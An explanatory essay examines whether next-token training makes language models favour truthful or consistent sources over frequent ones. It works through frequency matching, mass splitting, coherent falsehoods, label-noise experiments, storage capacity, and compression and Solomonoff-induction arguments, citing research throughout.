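# Does next-token training favour truthful and consistent sources?

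## What does a language model learn when its sources disagree?

A language model is a computer program that takes the opening of a sentence and assigns a probability to every word or fragment of a word that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on language models. Developers make a language model by gathering a huge amount of writing, much of it from the web, and adjusting the model until its probabilities fit that writing closely.

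The text a language model learns from contains contradictory claims. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, give an example about COVID vaccines. The CDC, the American public health agency, writes that most studies suggest the vaccines are safe, while the conspiracy site InfoWars writes that contaminants in them can trigger cancer. A training set may well contain both statements, with nothing to mark either as false. On what Joshi and colleagues call the classic view, the model will tend to repeat whichever statement is more frequent, true or not. Anyone who thinks that training favours truthful or consistent sources has to show that this view leaves something out. That requires knowing exactly what the view predicts, because some of its predictions already look like a preference for truth.

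### Next-token prediction and its penalty

Next-token prediction trains a model to assign high probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, describes the procedure. At each position in the training text, the model receives the real preceding tokens and produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The penalty, called the cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Using natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5, and 4.6 for 0.01. An algorithm called gradient descent then shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and the process repeats over the whole body of text.

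In next-token training, the "correct" token is the one the author wrote, and no human labels the data. If the author wrote something false, the model is trained to predict the false statement.

Jurafsky and Martin call this stage pretraining. Two more stages usually follow: instruction tuning, which trains the model on questions paired with suitable responses, and preference alignment, which rewards the kind of answer that people chose over an alternative. Both introduce somebody's judgement of what a good answer is. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that these stages can also remove errors the model picked up from its sources, such as common misconceptions. The puzzle about truth is sharpest in pretraining, before anyone has told the model which answers are good.

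### Why the loss favours matching the frequencies

Suppose 100 documents in the training data contain the words "The bridge opened in" followed by a year, and each year is a single token. Forty documents give the correct year, 1932. The other sixty give six different wrong years, with ten documents for each. Which probabilities give the model the lowest average loss after those words?

Situations like this are normal in language data. As Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, observes, the same context recurs in a large training set with different tokens after it: "She is excellent at her role as a" might continue with "doctor", "lawyer" or "mother", each at its own frequency. Write f(y) for the share of documents that give year y, and q(y) for the model's probability for that year. The average loss over the hundred documents is

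L = −Σ f(y) log q(y).

Now move a sliver of probability, ε, from year b to year a. The loss changes by approximately

ε × [ f(b)/q(b) − f(a)/q(a) ].

If the ratio f/q is higher for year a than for year b, moving a little probability from b to a lowers the loss. Such moves stop lowering the loss only when the ratio is the same for every year. Since the f's and the q's each add up to one, that ratio has to be 1, so the model minimises its loss by matching the frequencies, with q(y) = f(y) for every year.

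Thrampoulidis writes the same result as a sum, in which the loss equals the entropy of the data plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The entropy is the unpredictability that no model can remove, and the divergence measures the gap between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the data. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two match, so the best predictor for a given context assigns each token the frequency with which it followed that context.

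Frequency matching means giving each answer a probability equal to its share of the training data. When most sources are wrong, a model that does this has a lower loss than one that is confident in the true answer. In the bridge example, a frequency-matching model gives 1932 a probability of 40% and each wrong year 10%, and its average loss is 1.75. A model that gives 1932 a probability of 90% and divides the rest equally among the other six years has an average loss of 2.50, because it gives little probability to the years in the sixty wrong documents. Even a model that has learned only the list of seven years, and gives each the same probability, has a lower average loss (1.95).

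A small departure raises the loss only slightly, though. If the model's probability for 1932 rises from 40% to 50%, with the difference taken evenly from the wrong years, the average loss increases by only 0.02. Because the loss curve is flat near its lowest point, the loss will only weakly counteract some other feature of training if it tilts the model modestly towards one answer.

Kalai and colleagues argue that a model's probabilities can stray only so far from the training data before training strongly corrects them. They consider all the outputs to which a model gives more than some threshold probability, and scale those probabilities up or down together. If any such rescaling would lower the loss, training has not yet reached a minimum, and further training should make this simple adjustment if the model is flexible enough. Overall confidence should therefore be about right after pretraining.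 This is a much weaker condition than matching every frequency, because errors in individual answers can cancel out.

### Leading without a majority

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a decoding method then picks one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Low-temperature sampling also draws at random, but first shifts probability towards the likelier tokens. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, it squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one. As the temperature falls towards zero, the method becomes greedy decoding.

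In the bridge example, plain sampling from the frequency-matching model gives the right year 40% of the time and a wrong one 60% of the time, just as its sources do. At a temperature of 0.5, the model is right about 73% of the time, and under greedy decoding it is right every time. The model's underlying probabilities are the same in all three cases, with 60% on wrong years.

Mass splitting, the division of probability among many different wrong answers, lets one right answer lead even though nothing in training favoured it. Suppose a hundred documents each give a year for the same event, and the incorrect ones are divided evenly among six wrong years. Sixteen correct documents would be enough for the right year to lead, since each wrong year would appear in only fourteen.

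Comparing answers in pairs produces the same illusion. Set 1932 against any single wrong year and it wins, 40 to 10. Anyone who scored the model on six such comparisons would record six wins out of six and might conclude that it had a sense of the truth. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, makes the general point. If half of the training data is right and the errors take N equally common forms, a model that merely reproduces frequencies gives 0.5 to the right answer and 0.5/N to each wrong one, so it wins every comparison as soon as N is 2. His remedy is to divide the probability of the correct answer by the summed probability of the correct answer and every possible wrong one. On that measure, the correct share, the bridge model scores 0.4, which is exactly the share of documents that were right.

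Jurafsky and Martin say that in practice nobody uses greedy decoding with large models, because the resulting text is generic and repetitive. But some researchers, including Joshi and colleagues, do use it in tests. A model can therefore reliably give the right answer in a test even when its probabilities are no more accurate than its sources.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) examine what this means for whether a model can outperform the people it learned from. They assume that every source contributes equally on every question, and that the model has unlimited data and can represent any function. The model that minimises the loss is then the average of its sources, so it cannot score higher than the best of them. Low-temperature sampling turns this average into a vote, which can let the model outperform every source. They call this a majority vote, but a plurality is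 enough, as in the bridge example, where no answer has a majority.

### When the wrong sources agree

Votes have a well-known weakness. Let the sixty wrong documents all give 1923, perhaps because they all copied one guidebook. The number of wrong documents has not changed, and neither has the total probability on falsehood. Almost everything else has:

| Frequency-matching model | Sixty wrong documents, six different years | Sixty wrong documents, one year |
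|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right year | 40% | 40% |
| Probability of the leading wrong year | 10% | 60% |
| All wrong years together | 60% | 60% |
| Answer under greedy decoding | right | wrong |
| Right answers at temperature 1 | 40% | 40% |
| Right answers at temperature 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| Lowest possible average loss | 1.75 | 0.67 |

Sharpening the probabilities, which made the right answer more likely before, now makes it less likely. The last row also matters, because documents that agree on a falsehood are easier to predict than documents that make different errors, and the loss measures only how well the model predicts.

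Scattered falsehood consists of errors that differ from one another and follow no rule the model can learn, while in coherent falsehood the errors agree with one another or follow a single learnable rule. Errors that follow a rule can still differ. For example, if a guidebook dates every bridge from the laying of its foundation stone, its wrong years will vary from bridge to bridge, but anyone who knows the rule can predict them.

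*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes nearly the same distinction between independent and shared errors. When sources make independent errors, a vote among them cancels the errors out, but it does not correct a misconception they share. Abreu and colleagues think shared misconceptions are common, since non-experts tend to get a subject wrong in the same ways. If that is right, a vote would correct typing mistakes and bad guesses but not most of the falsehoods people worry about.

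Splitting can also put the true answer at a disadvantage. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) point out in *Surface Form Competition* that a language model assigns probability to strings of text, so different wordings of one answer compete with each other. In their example, a model asked for the most populous nation in North America may rank "Canada" above "U.S. of A.", because most of the probability for the right country has gone to "United States" and its other names. Suppose the forty correct bridge documents were divided equally among five phrasings ("the spring of 1932", "May 1932" and so on), while each wrong year had a single phrasing. Each wrong string would then appear in ten documents, and each correct one in only eight. The original bridge example assumes that the truth takes one form and errors take many, which is not always the case in real text.

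### What would count as weighting

A model can therefore favour a true answer over scattered false ones without any bias in learning. This means that correct answers under greedy decoding and repeated pairwise wins are not evidence that training gives some sources more weight than others. Weighting has to mean that the model departs from frequency matching by giving an answer more or less probability than its share of the data.

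In the first version of the bridge example, a model that gives 1932 a probability of 55% shows weighting. A model that gives it 40% does not, even if it answers correctly every time. The 55% could come from a preference for either truth or consistency, because the forty correct documents agree with each other and the sixty wrong ones do not. When the sixty wrong documents also agree with each other, both sides are consistent, so only a preference for truth should lift 1932 above 40%.

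A model also isn't weighting sources when it favours the truth only because true answers are more frequent in its training data. Zhang and colleagues assume that every source is equally likely to address every question. Abreu and colleagues drop that assumption, since lawyers comment on law more than other people do. They show that, with two sources, a model can outdo both only if the source with the better answers on a question also tends to write about it more. If bridge engineers wrote most of the documents about bridges, the forty might become seventy, and a frequency-matching model would improve accordingly while still treating every document alike.

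### Context changes which frequencies apply

So far the prompt has been the same four words. Real prompts contain more, and the model should match the frequency *given* everything that came before. Suppose fifty of the hundred documents come from county archives, of which thirty are right, and fifty from message boards, of which ten are right. The overall figure is still 40%. But the model should give 1932 a probability of 60% after a prompt that begins "County archive record:" and 20% after one in the style of a message board. A model that does both is matching frequencies perfectly. More accurate answers to questions in formal prose are therefore not enough to show a bias towards truth, because frequency matching can produce them too.

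A named source is the most obvious cue to who is writing a text, but style and earlier claims in the text are also cues. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) imagines an encyclopaedia written by a committee with incompatible beliefs. A third of the members believe one set of propositions, a third believe another, and a third believe everything in both. Each article is unsigned and has a single author. The encyclopaedia as a whole is incoherent, but an article by a member of the first group is coherent. To predict the rest of an article, a model has to work out who is probably writing it.

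If the two sets of claims are the same size and do not overlap, and authors draw claims at random from what they believe, the chance that an article's first claim comes from the first set is one half. A claim from that set rules out the second group of authors and makes the author twice as likely to belong to the first group as to the group that believes everything. The chance that the next claim also comes from the first set is then five in six. After four such claims in a row, it is 97%. The model is not told that authors exist, but earlier claims help predict later ones, so a model that uses them has a lower loss.

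Long prompts complicate the baseline. Short phrases recur thousands of times in a large training set, but a prompt of several dozen words has usually never occurred before, so the model has no frequency to copy. It has to treat the new prompt as similar to some old ones, and much of any bias could enter here because the data do not determine which ones. For example, the model could treat a question in formal prose from an unknown website as more like the archives or more like the message boards.

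### Where a departure might come from

*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) proves that the true distribution of the text minimises the loss, but adds that no real model can match it exactly, because optimisation is imperfect, data are finite and a given network cannot express every function. Real models therefore depart from the frequencies somewhere, though not necessarily towards the truth. In *LLM Biases*, for instance, Han, Hu and Zhang (2026) analyse recommendation systems built on the same architecture as language models and show how small differences in frequency can grow into disproportionate exposure. A similar effect in language models would favour 1932 when the mistaken sources give different years, but 1923 when they agree.

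The departure of most interest here resembles what researchers on cultural evolution call content bias, a learner's tendency to adopt some ideas over others because of their content rather than who says them or how many people do. A language model with a similar bias would assign different probabilities to two answers because of their content, even if the answers were equally frequent and had equally good sources.

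Four candidate causes recur in the literature. One is limited capacity. A model has a fixed number of parameters, and storing a separate list of wrong years for each of ten thousand bridges takes more of them than storing a single regularity. Another is simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to settle on functions with short descriptions, or to learn them first. Either could work against scattered errors, but neither obviously protects against a falsehood that is as simple as the truth.

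The remaining two concern sources. Joshi and colleagues propose that models infer a persona, a cluster of speakers with shared features, and that truthful speakers have enough in common to form one. Where the data already fix the frequencies for a given kind of speaker, inferring a persona only helps the model match them. Where the data don't, it could make a difference. For example, the model could apply the archives' reliability on bridges to a question about tunnels. Learned trust in markers would act earlier, during training. If text with a certain marker, such as a web address, has been a good guide to other text, the model might come to learn more strongly from later documents with that marker. If two documents then made opposite claims once each, and only one had the marker, that one would affect the model more.

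## Why is learning not proportional to how often something is said?

The loss is lowest for a model that matches the frequencies in its training data. But a real model has a limited number of parameters and trains for a limited number of steps. Because of both limits, how well the model learns a statement is not proportional to how often the statement appears. Both limits also affect documents that agree with each other differently from documents that don't.

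### How updates add up

For each example in a batch, gradient descent computes the small change to the parameters that would most quickly lower the loss on that example. It then adds these changes together. In a toy model with two parameters, document A might produce the change (1, 1) and document B the change (1, −1), which sum to (2, 0). The first parameter moves twice as far as either document alone would have moved it, because both changes are in the same direction, while the second doesn't move because the changes cancel.

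With more documents, the pushes cancel only partially. If 100 documents each push the first parameter up by 1 and the second up or down by 1 at random, the first moves by 100 and the second typically by about 10.

In *Coherent Gradients*, Chatterjee (2020) proposed that this explains why neural networks find general patterns in real data even when they are large enough to memorise every example. He compares two extremes for m examples whose gradients are equally long. One training step lowers the loss in proportion to m if the gradients point in unrelated directions, and in proportion to m² if they are all the same. A hundred examples that agree therefore lower the loss about a hundred times as fast as a hundred unrelated ones.

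To test the idea, Chatterjee trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, after shuffling the labels on a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the images. When the data contained both correct and shuffled labels, the network learned the correct ones faster. By the end of training, it had fitted the shuffled labels too. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) shows with toy examples that a different procedure, based on the median gradient, would discard the directions that only a few examples support. Ordinary training includes those directions, so a network can still learn idiosyncratic errors, although it learns them late.

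The bridge example shows why the advantage can be temporary. Suppose the model starts by giving each of the seven years the same probability, about 14%. The total push on each year's score is proportional to the number of documents that give that year, minus the number the model currently predicts. For 1932 that is 40 − 14, or +26, and for each wrong year it is 10 − 14, or −4. At first, then, the score for 1932 rises and the scores for the wrong years fall. The pushes shrink to zero as the probabilities approach the years' frequencies in the documents, so agreement between documents speeds up learning, but the probabilities still end at those frequencies. If the sixty wrong documents all say 1923, the push towards 1923 starts at +46, and its score initially rises faster than the score for 1932.

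### Learning from mostly wrong labels

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added up to 100 randomly labelled images for each one. On MNIST, a network trained with 100 randomly labelled images for each correctly labelled one still classified 91% of new digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, another network scored 85% with ten random labels for each correct one.

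Rolnick and colleagues suggest that the updates from random labels roughly cancel out, leaving a small update in the right direction. Larger batches made the networks more tolerant of noise, as expected if this explanation is right. When the researchers simulated a batch of unlimited size, adding noise did not reduce accuracy, because it made the correct update smaller without changing its direction.

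A network that merely matched label frequencies could also score 91% after training on data in which 89% of the labels are wrong, so that score need not reflect a preference for truth. A random label is right one time in ten, so out of every 101 labels on pictures of a 3, about eleven will be "3" and about ten will be each of the other digits. A frequency-matching network therefore gives the right digit a probability of 10.9% and each wrong digit 9.9%. Because mass splitting again divides the wrong labels among nine digits, the right digit is the top answer, which is all the test counts.

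*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves a matching theoretical result. With K classes and evenly spread errors, suitable networks approach the best possible accuracy as the data grow, provided that the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K. For ten classes the limit is 90%, the point at which the right label stops being the most common one.

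Errors in real data are rarely spread this evenly, so Rolnick and colleagues also tried structured noise. With twenty noisy labels for each correct one, they made a particular wrong label more and more common until it was as common as the right one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under even noise until the two labels were nearly tied. The experiment stopped at the tie. Past that point, the wrong label would be the most common one, and a frequency-matching network would give it the highest probability.

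One of their findings does depart from simple proportion. With ten random labels for each correct one, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy, and with fifty it needed about 10,000. With fewer correct labels than that, it did much worse, even though their share was the same. The correct label's slim lead over the wrong ones is useful only if there are enough examples to distinguish it from chance.

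### How much a model can store

A model can also run out of capacity to store facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this capacity by training models on biographies of invented people. A program chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random, so a model could predict them only by memorising them. Each person's details contained about 48 bits of information, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer with even odds.

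Repeating each fact ten times as often in training only roughly doubled how much models stored. Models of between 1 million and 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. At those rates, a model with 100 million parameters could store facts about roughly four million people with 1,000 repetitions and two million with 100.

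More recent estimates vary. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) puts typical capacity at 2 to 4 bits per parameter and argues that a model close to its limit has to lose old content to absorb new content. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, think that earlier experiments underestimated capacity because they trained too briefly and tuned their settings too little. They found that the width a network needs, meaning the number of values it uses to represent each token, grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts. The network still needs considerable storage, because it also keeps a table with an entry for every name, and in these experiments the table grew along with the number of facts.

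Basareh and colleagues also found that networks store facts more efficiently when the facts follow rules. For example, if one town is twinned with another, the second is also twinned with the first, so a model that has learned this rule needs to store each pair only once. An invented list of twinned towns that followed the same rule would take just as little storage.

### Useful and junk biographies

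Most web text contains little that a model could usefully memorise. To imitate this, Allen-Zhu and Li took one eighth of their training text from biographies they called useful, each repeated 100 times. The rest was "junk", biographies of people drawn from a pool of 100 million, each appearing about once or less on average. The models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as models trained without junk at 100 exposures. Repeating the useful biographies more often recovered most of the loss. Relative to the same baseline, the models stored a third as much at 300 exposures, two thirds at 600 and about three quarters at 1,000.

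Junk about only 1,000 people, repeated over and over, did no harm. A marker also helped a great deal. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token at the start of every useful biography, much as a web page might begin with "wikipedia.org", the loss at 100 exposures shrank from twentyfold to twofold. At 300 exposures it disappeared. Nobody had told the models what the token meant. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that language models can detect which web domains are rich in knowledge and learn more from them. (Gradient alignment is one proposed account of how such learned trust could arise.)

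But the "useful" biographies were simply the repeated ones. The same kind of random generator produced both sets, and neither was more accurate. A marker on constantly repeated propaganda should therefore help a model memorise the propaganda, while a marker on an accurate source might help much less if each of the source's facts appeared only once.

### Facts too rare to learn

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer of each of thousands of trivia questions. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were ten thousand. Frequency matching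 alone would not predict this, since "Florence" makes up the same share of the answers whether ten documents all say it or ten thousand do.

Human annotators who could read the relevant text did best on questions about the rarest facts, which is evidence that these questions are not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also retrained a smaller model after deleting the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Its accuracy dropped sharply on the questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion, which suggests that training on those documents had made the model more accurate.

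Models learn almost nothing about some facts that appear below a certain frequency in the training text. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on a mixture of invented biographies and ordinary web text. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the biographies when they made up 30% of the mixture, and about 80% of them when they made up 40%. Longer training hardly helped below the threshold. A model with 70 million parameters still recalled almost none after training on each biography about 3,000 times, in a mixture that was 20% biographies.

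Gu and colleagues explain the jump by comparing a model to someone packing a knapsack. Storing one bit about a fact lowers the average loss in proportion to how often the fact comes up. A model with limited space does best to spend each bit where it lowers the loss most. If the patterns of ordinary web text offer a better return, the biographies get no space at all. On this account, the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is

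f_min ∝ 1 / M^(α+1),

where M is the model's capacity and α describes how quickly its loss on web text falls as capacity grows. The theory predicted an exponent of about 1.28, and experiments gave 1.15. Doubling the size of a model would then cut the minimum frequency to a little under half.

A model can therefore learn more facts when its training data contains fewer of them. The 410-million-parameter model had recalled almost nothing from one mixture. When Gu and colleagues removed nearly half the biographies from it and repeated the rest more often, accuracy rose to about 40%. When they kept slightly more of the biographies (62.5% of the original set), accuracy was again almost zero.

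How much a model learns from rare content also depends on whether later training undoes it. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) found that a small model improves slightly with each example of a rare task, but updates from common material reverse the improvement before the next example. With the overall frequency held constant, longer gaps between examples led to worse learning. Larger models fit the common material well enough that it produces only weak updates, so they retain what they learned from rare tasks. When Huang and colleagues added unfamiliar tasks to the training data of models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters, only the larger models learned the rarest tasks. The same mechanism could explain the junk experiment. A model soon learns about a thousand people who appear repeatedly and stops changing in response to text about them, while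 text about new people keeps disrupting what it has stored.

Larger models have lower thresholds, but frequency still matters for them. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models by asking for scholarly references on 24 topics and checking whether the references were real. Across 16 models with up to 405 billion parameters, model size and the number of publications on a topic, both on logarithmic scales, explained 60% of the variation in reference quality. Quality followed a smooth S-shaped curve instead of jumping at a threshold. This is compatible with Gu and colleagues' findings, as they expect thresholds for single facts to blur together in varied material.

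### When two accounts compete for space

The knapsack argument also applies to sources that disagree. Suppose a model initially assigns equal probability to a hundred opening years for the bridge, and each year takes the same amount of space to store. When the errors are scattered, storing 1932 lowers the loss about six times as much as adding one of the wrong years afterwards. A model short of space might therefore store only 1932.

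A model with limited capacity should still assign 1932 a probability of 40%, because that is how often the documents state that year. It now spreads the remaining 60% over 99 other years, at about 0.6% each. Comparing 1932 only with the six wrong years in the documents would give it a share of 92%, but its probability is still 40%. Limited capacity can therefore make the right answer look heavily favoured without making it more probable.

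When false sources agree with each other, a model can give the true answer a lower probability than its share of the sources. Suppose 90 documents give the wrong year, 1923, and ten give the right one, 1932. Remembering 1923 lowers the loss about eight times as much as adding 1932. A model that remembers only 1923 gives the true year a probability of about 0.1%, although a tenth of its sources support it. With a split of 60 to 40, remembering each year lowers the loss by almost the same amount, so training would seldom favour keeping just one.

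Current models tend to leave out the less common account. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on obscure facts for which reputable sources give conflicting answers, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. The best model gave both accounts for 52.4% of the questions and failed completely on only 2.4%. Models were more likely to give only one account when the documents in a public web collection were split more unevenly between the two, and more likely to give both when more documents supported the minority account. However, that collection is only a stand-in for the models' own training data, and a model can omit an account it has stored. Turning on step-by-step reasoning raised the share of complete answers by 14 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol.

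Repetition therefore helps a statement by lifting it over the threshold, securing it space in the model and restoring it when other updates have eroded it. Consistency helps because matching updates add up and because a rule takes less space than a list of exceptions, an advantage closely related to simplicity bias. None of these advantages depends on truth. If someone swapped the labels of all the 3s and 8s in MNIST, the updates would line up just as well, and a network would learn the false labels as quickly as the true ones.

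## Does gradient descent prefer simple content?

A rule takes less space than a list of exceptions, and some researchers argue from this that training should favour the truth. They reason that predicting text well means compressing it, that the best compression of a text is the simplest account of what produced it, and that truth is more orderly than error. Only the first of these claims, the link between prediction and compression, is a theorem.

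### Prediction as compression

Any model that predicts text can also compress it. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, describe the standard method, arithmetic coding. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens, giving each a stretch as wide as its probability under the model. It keeps the stretch that belongs to the actual first token, divides that among the possible second tokens, and carries on to the end of the text. Any binary fraction whose range falls within the final stretch identifies the whole text. Probable texts end in wide stretches, and a short fraction is enough to pick out a wide stretch. The length of the code in bits is almost exactly

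−Σ log₂ q(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁),

where q is the probability the model gave to each token xₜ after the tokens before it.

This sum is the total cross-entropy loss over the text, using base-2 logarithms. The documents in the bridge example therefore take fewer bits to encode when the wrong ones all agree with each other.

The equivalence holds for any data a model can process as a sequence. Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text, to compress patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%. PNG, an image format, compressed the patches to 58.5%, and FLAC, an audio format, compressed the speech to 30.3%.

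Those figures leave out the model, which anyone who wanted to decompress the files would also need. A full account has two parts:

L(M) + L(D|M).

Under the minimum description length principle, the best model is the one with the smallest description length, L(M) + L(D|M). L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, or theory, and L(D|M) is the number needed to describe the data once the model is known. A model that memorises everything makes L(D|M) tiny but L(M) enormous, while a model that captures no patterns in the data has a tiny L(M) but an enormous L(D|M).

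The two ways of counting can give very different results. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, compresses a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size. When Delétang and colleagues added the parameters, at two bytes each, the total was fourteen times the size of the original. Ordinary training minimises the loss, L(D|M), while the number of parameters stays fixed. If training favours simple theories, something other than the loss must be responsible.

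Compression can also be measured by having the sender and the receiver start with identical untrained networks and train them on the text as it arrives. The receiver then needs only the training program, which is short. The model still adds to the total number of bits, because the network predicts the early text badly and that text takes many bits to send. Delétang and colleagues note that large networks compress better on this measure. Here a pattern is simple (it adds few bits) if the network learns it quickly, whether or not a person would find it simple.

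### A thousand arithmetic problems

A training corpus could contain two documents for each of 1,000 arithmetic problems, one with the right answer and one with a wrong answer. In the first version of this corpus, the author of each wrong document picks at random from twelve plausible errors. In the second, every wrong document follows the same false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c.

Krestnikov writes the description length of such a corpus as the sum of the lengths of the two theories, a label for which theory each document follows, and the answers given those labels. Suppose each rule takes 50 bits to state, and so does the recipe for generating the twelve errors. If each document is treated separately, the label takes one bit, and a choice among twelve equally likely errors takes log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits.

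| Bits needed | Random errors | One false rule |
|---|---|---|
| True rule | 50 | 50 |
| Recipe for the errors, or false rule | 50 | 50 |
| Labels for 2,000 documents | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 right answers | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 wrong answers | 3,585 | 0 |
| Total | 5,685 | 2,100 |

Krestnikov predicted from this reasoning that compression would favour the truth over random errors but not over coherent falsehood. The true rule encodes all the right answers compactly, while each random error has to be encoded separately, so the right answers should get more of the probability. A single false rule is as compact as the true one, so the two should get about equal probability when they appear equally often.

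The second half follows from the sums, but the first doesn't. If a model raised the probability of a right document from 50% to 60%, the labels would cost 2,059 bits instead of 2,000, and the random errors would still cost 3,585. The shortest description of either corpus treats right and wrong documents as equally likely, which is frequency matching again. Writing the random errors into the model would not help either, since it would only move 3,585 bits from L(D|M) to L(M). (If each error appeared ten times, memorising it would pay.)

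Because random errors require long descriptions, a model can be expected to learn the true rule and leave the individual errors unlearned. That could matter for problems outside the corpus, where there are no frequencies to match and the model has to extend something it has learned. But it does not imply a probability above one half on problems that the corpus covers. A graded preference for short descriptions also looks doubtful, since the correct share did not rise when Krestnikov trained models on false rules of increasing length.

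### The Solomonoff argument

The most ambitious version of the compression argument goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who described an ideal method of prediction in the 1960s. It considers every computer program whose output begins with the text seen so far. Each program gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is its length in bits, so a 10-bit program counts about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit one. The method then predicts whatever the programs print next, in proportion to their weights. The prior probability of a text x is

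M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p),

summed over all programs p whose output begins with x. No computer can calculate M exactly, although programs can approximate it.

Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, argue that training a language model approximates Solomonoff induction. They turn the trained model into a program that prints a text x. The program contains the model, the compressed text, the number of steps needed to decompress it, and a random seed for continuing it. Training lowers the loss, which shortens the compressed text and therefore the program, and Solomonoff induction gives shorter programs more weight. Wan and Mei conclude that training is an implicit search for the shortest programs that generate the training data.

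The weak point is that Wan and Mei leave the model's length out of the sum. They build the parameters into the machine that runs the programs, because the parameters stay fixed after training. In theory this is allowed, since switching from one universal machine to another changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant. But here the constant is the whole trained model, which is fourteen gigabytes for Llama 2. It is also the only term that would penalise a complicated theory, so a network that had memorised all 1,000 random errors would score very well.

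Wan and Mei gave models a few worked examples before a classification task. Examples that were difficult for a model helped it more than easy ones, by 0.1 to 13 percentage points. This result is useful for choosing examples, but many theories would predict it.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, object that the loss contains no term for program length and that minimising it leads only to frequency matching. They accept that a network might still learn something like Solomonoff's method. They also accept Wan and Mei's construction as a lower bound, because its programs are among those that make up M. That these programs carry most of M's weight is a further assumption, which Wan and Mei made explicit in later work.

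Zenil and colleagues, who favour explicitly searching through programs, also tested how well 26 language models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters predicted sequences of digits generated by small programs. They compared the models with a simple method that keeps running counts of the digits. A Solomonoff-style mixture that gives this method a weight of one tenth can never need more than log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits more than the method does, however long the sequence. No model stayed within that limit. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the counting method and the median model was 36.5 bits behind. Over longer sequences, three models levelled off at 7 to 13 bits behind, as a mixture with a smaller weight on counting would, while others kept falling further behind. The models were already trained and read the digits in a prompt, so the results bear more on Wan and Mei's claim about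 prediction than on what models retain from training.

Suppose that Wan and Mei are right all the same. Truth would still gain very little. They cite a theorem that limits the total squared error of Solomonoff's method to

½ ln 2 · K(μ) + c,

where μ is the process that generates the data, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for it, and c is a constant. Since the total is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero, and the predictions converge on the probabilities of μ. For a language model, μ is people writing, mistakes included. Solomonoff's ideal learner would therefore end up giving right answers a probability of 50% in both versions of the arithmetic corpus. Its preference for short programs matters while evidence is scarce and fades as evidence accumulates, although it can matter more in chains where each learner trains on the last one's output.

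### Random networks mostly compute simple functions

A preference for simplicity could also come from the network instead of the loss. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, looked for this preference in untrained networks. Their small network took seven yes-or-no inputs and gave one yes-or-no output. These inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a string of 128 zeros and ones, with one digit for each combination's output, describes everything the network does. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ such strings.

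Valle Pérez and colleagues set the parameters at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared. Some functions appeared many times, whereas hardly any would have appeared twice if all were equally likely. All of the frequent ones had low Lempel–Ziv complexity, which measures how far a string can be shortened by reusing stretches that occurred earlier. The counts fitted a curve that implies a range of 39 orders of magnitude between the most and least likely functions. Most of that range is extrapolated, because ten billion samples can directly show only about ten orders of magnitude. The bias exists because a great many parameter settings produce the same simple function, while very few produce any particular complex one.

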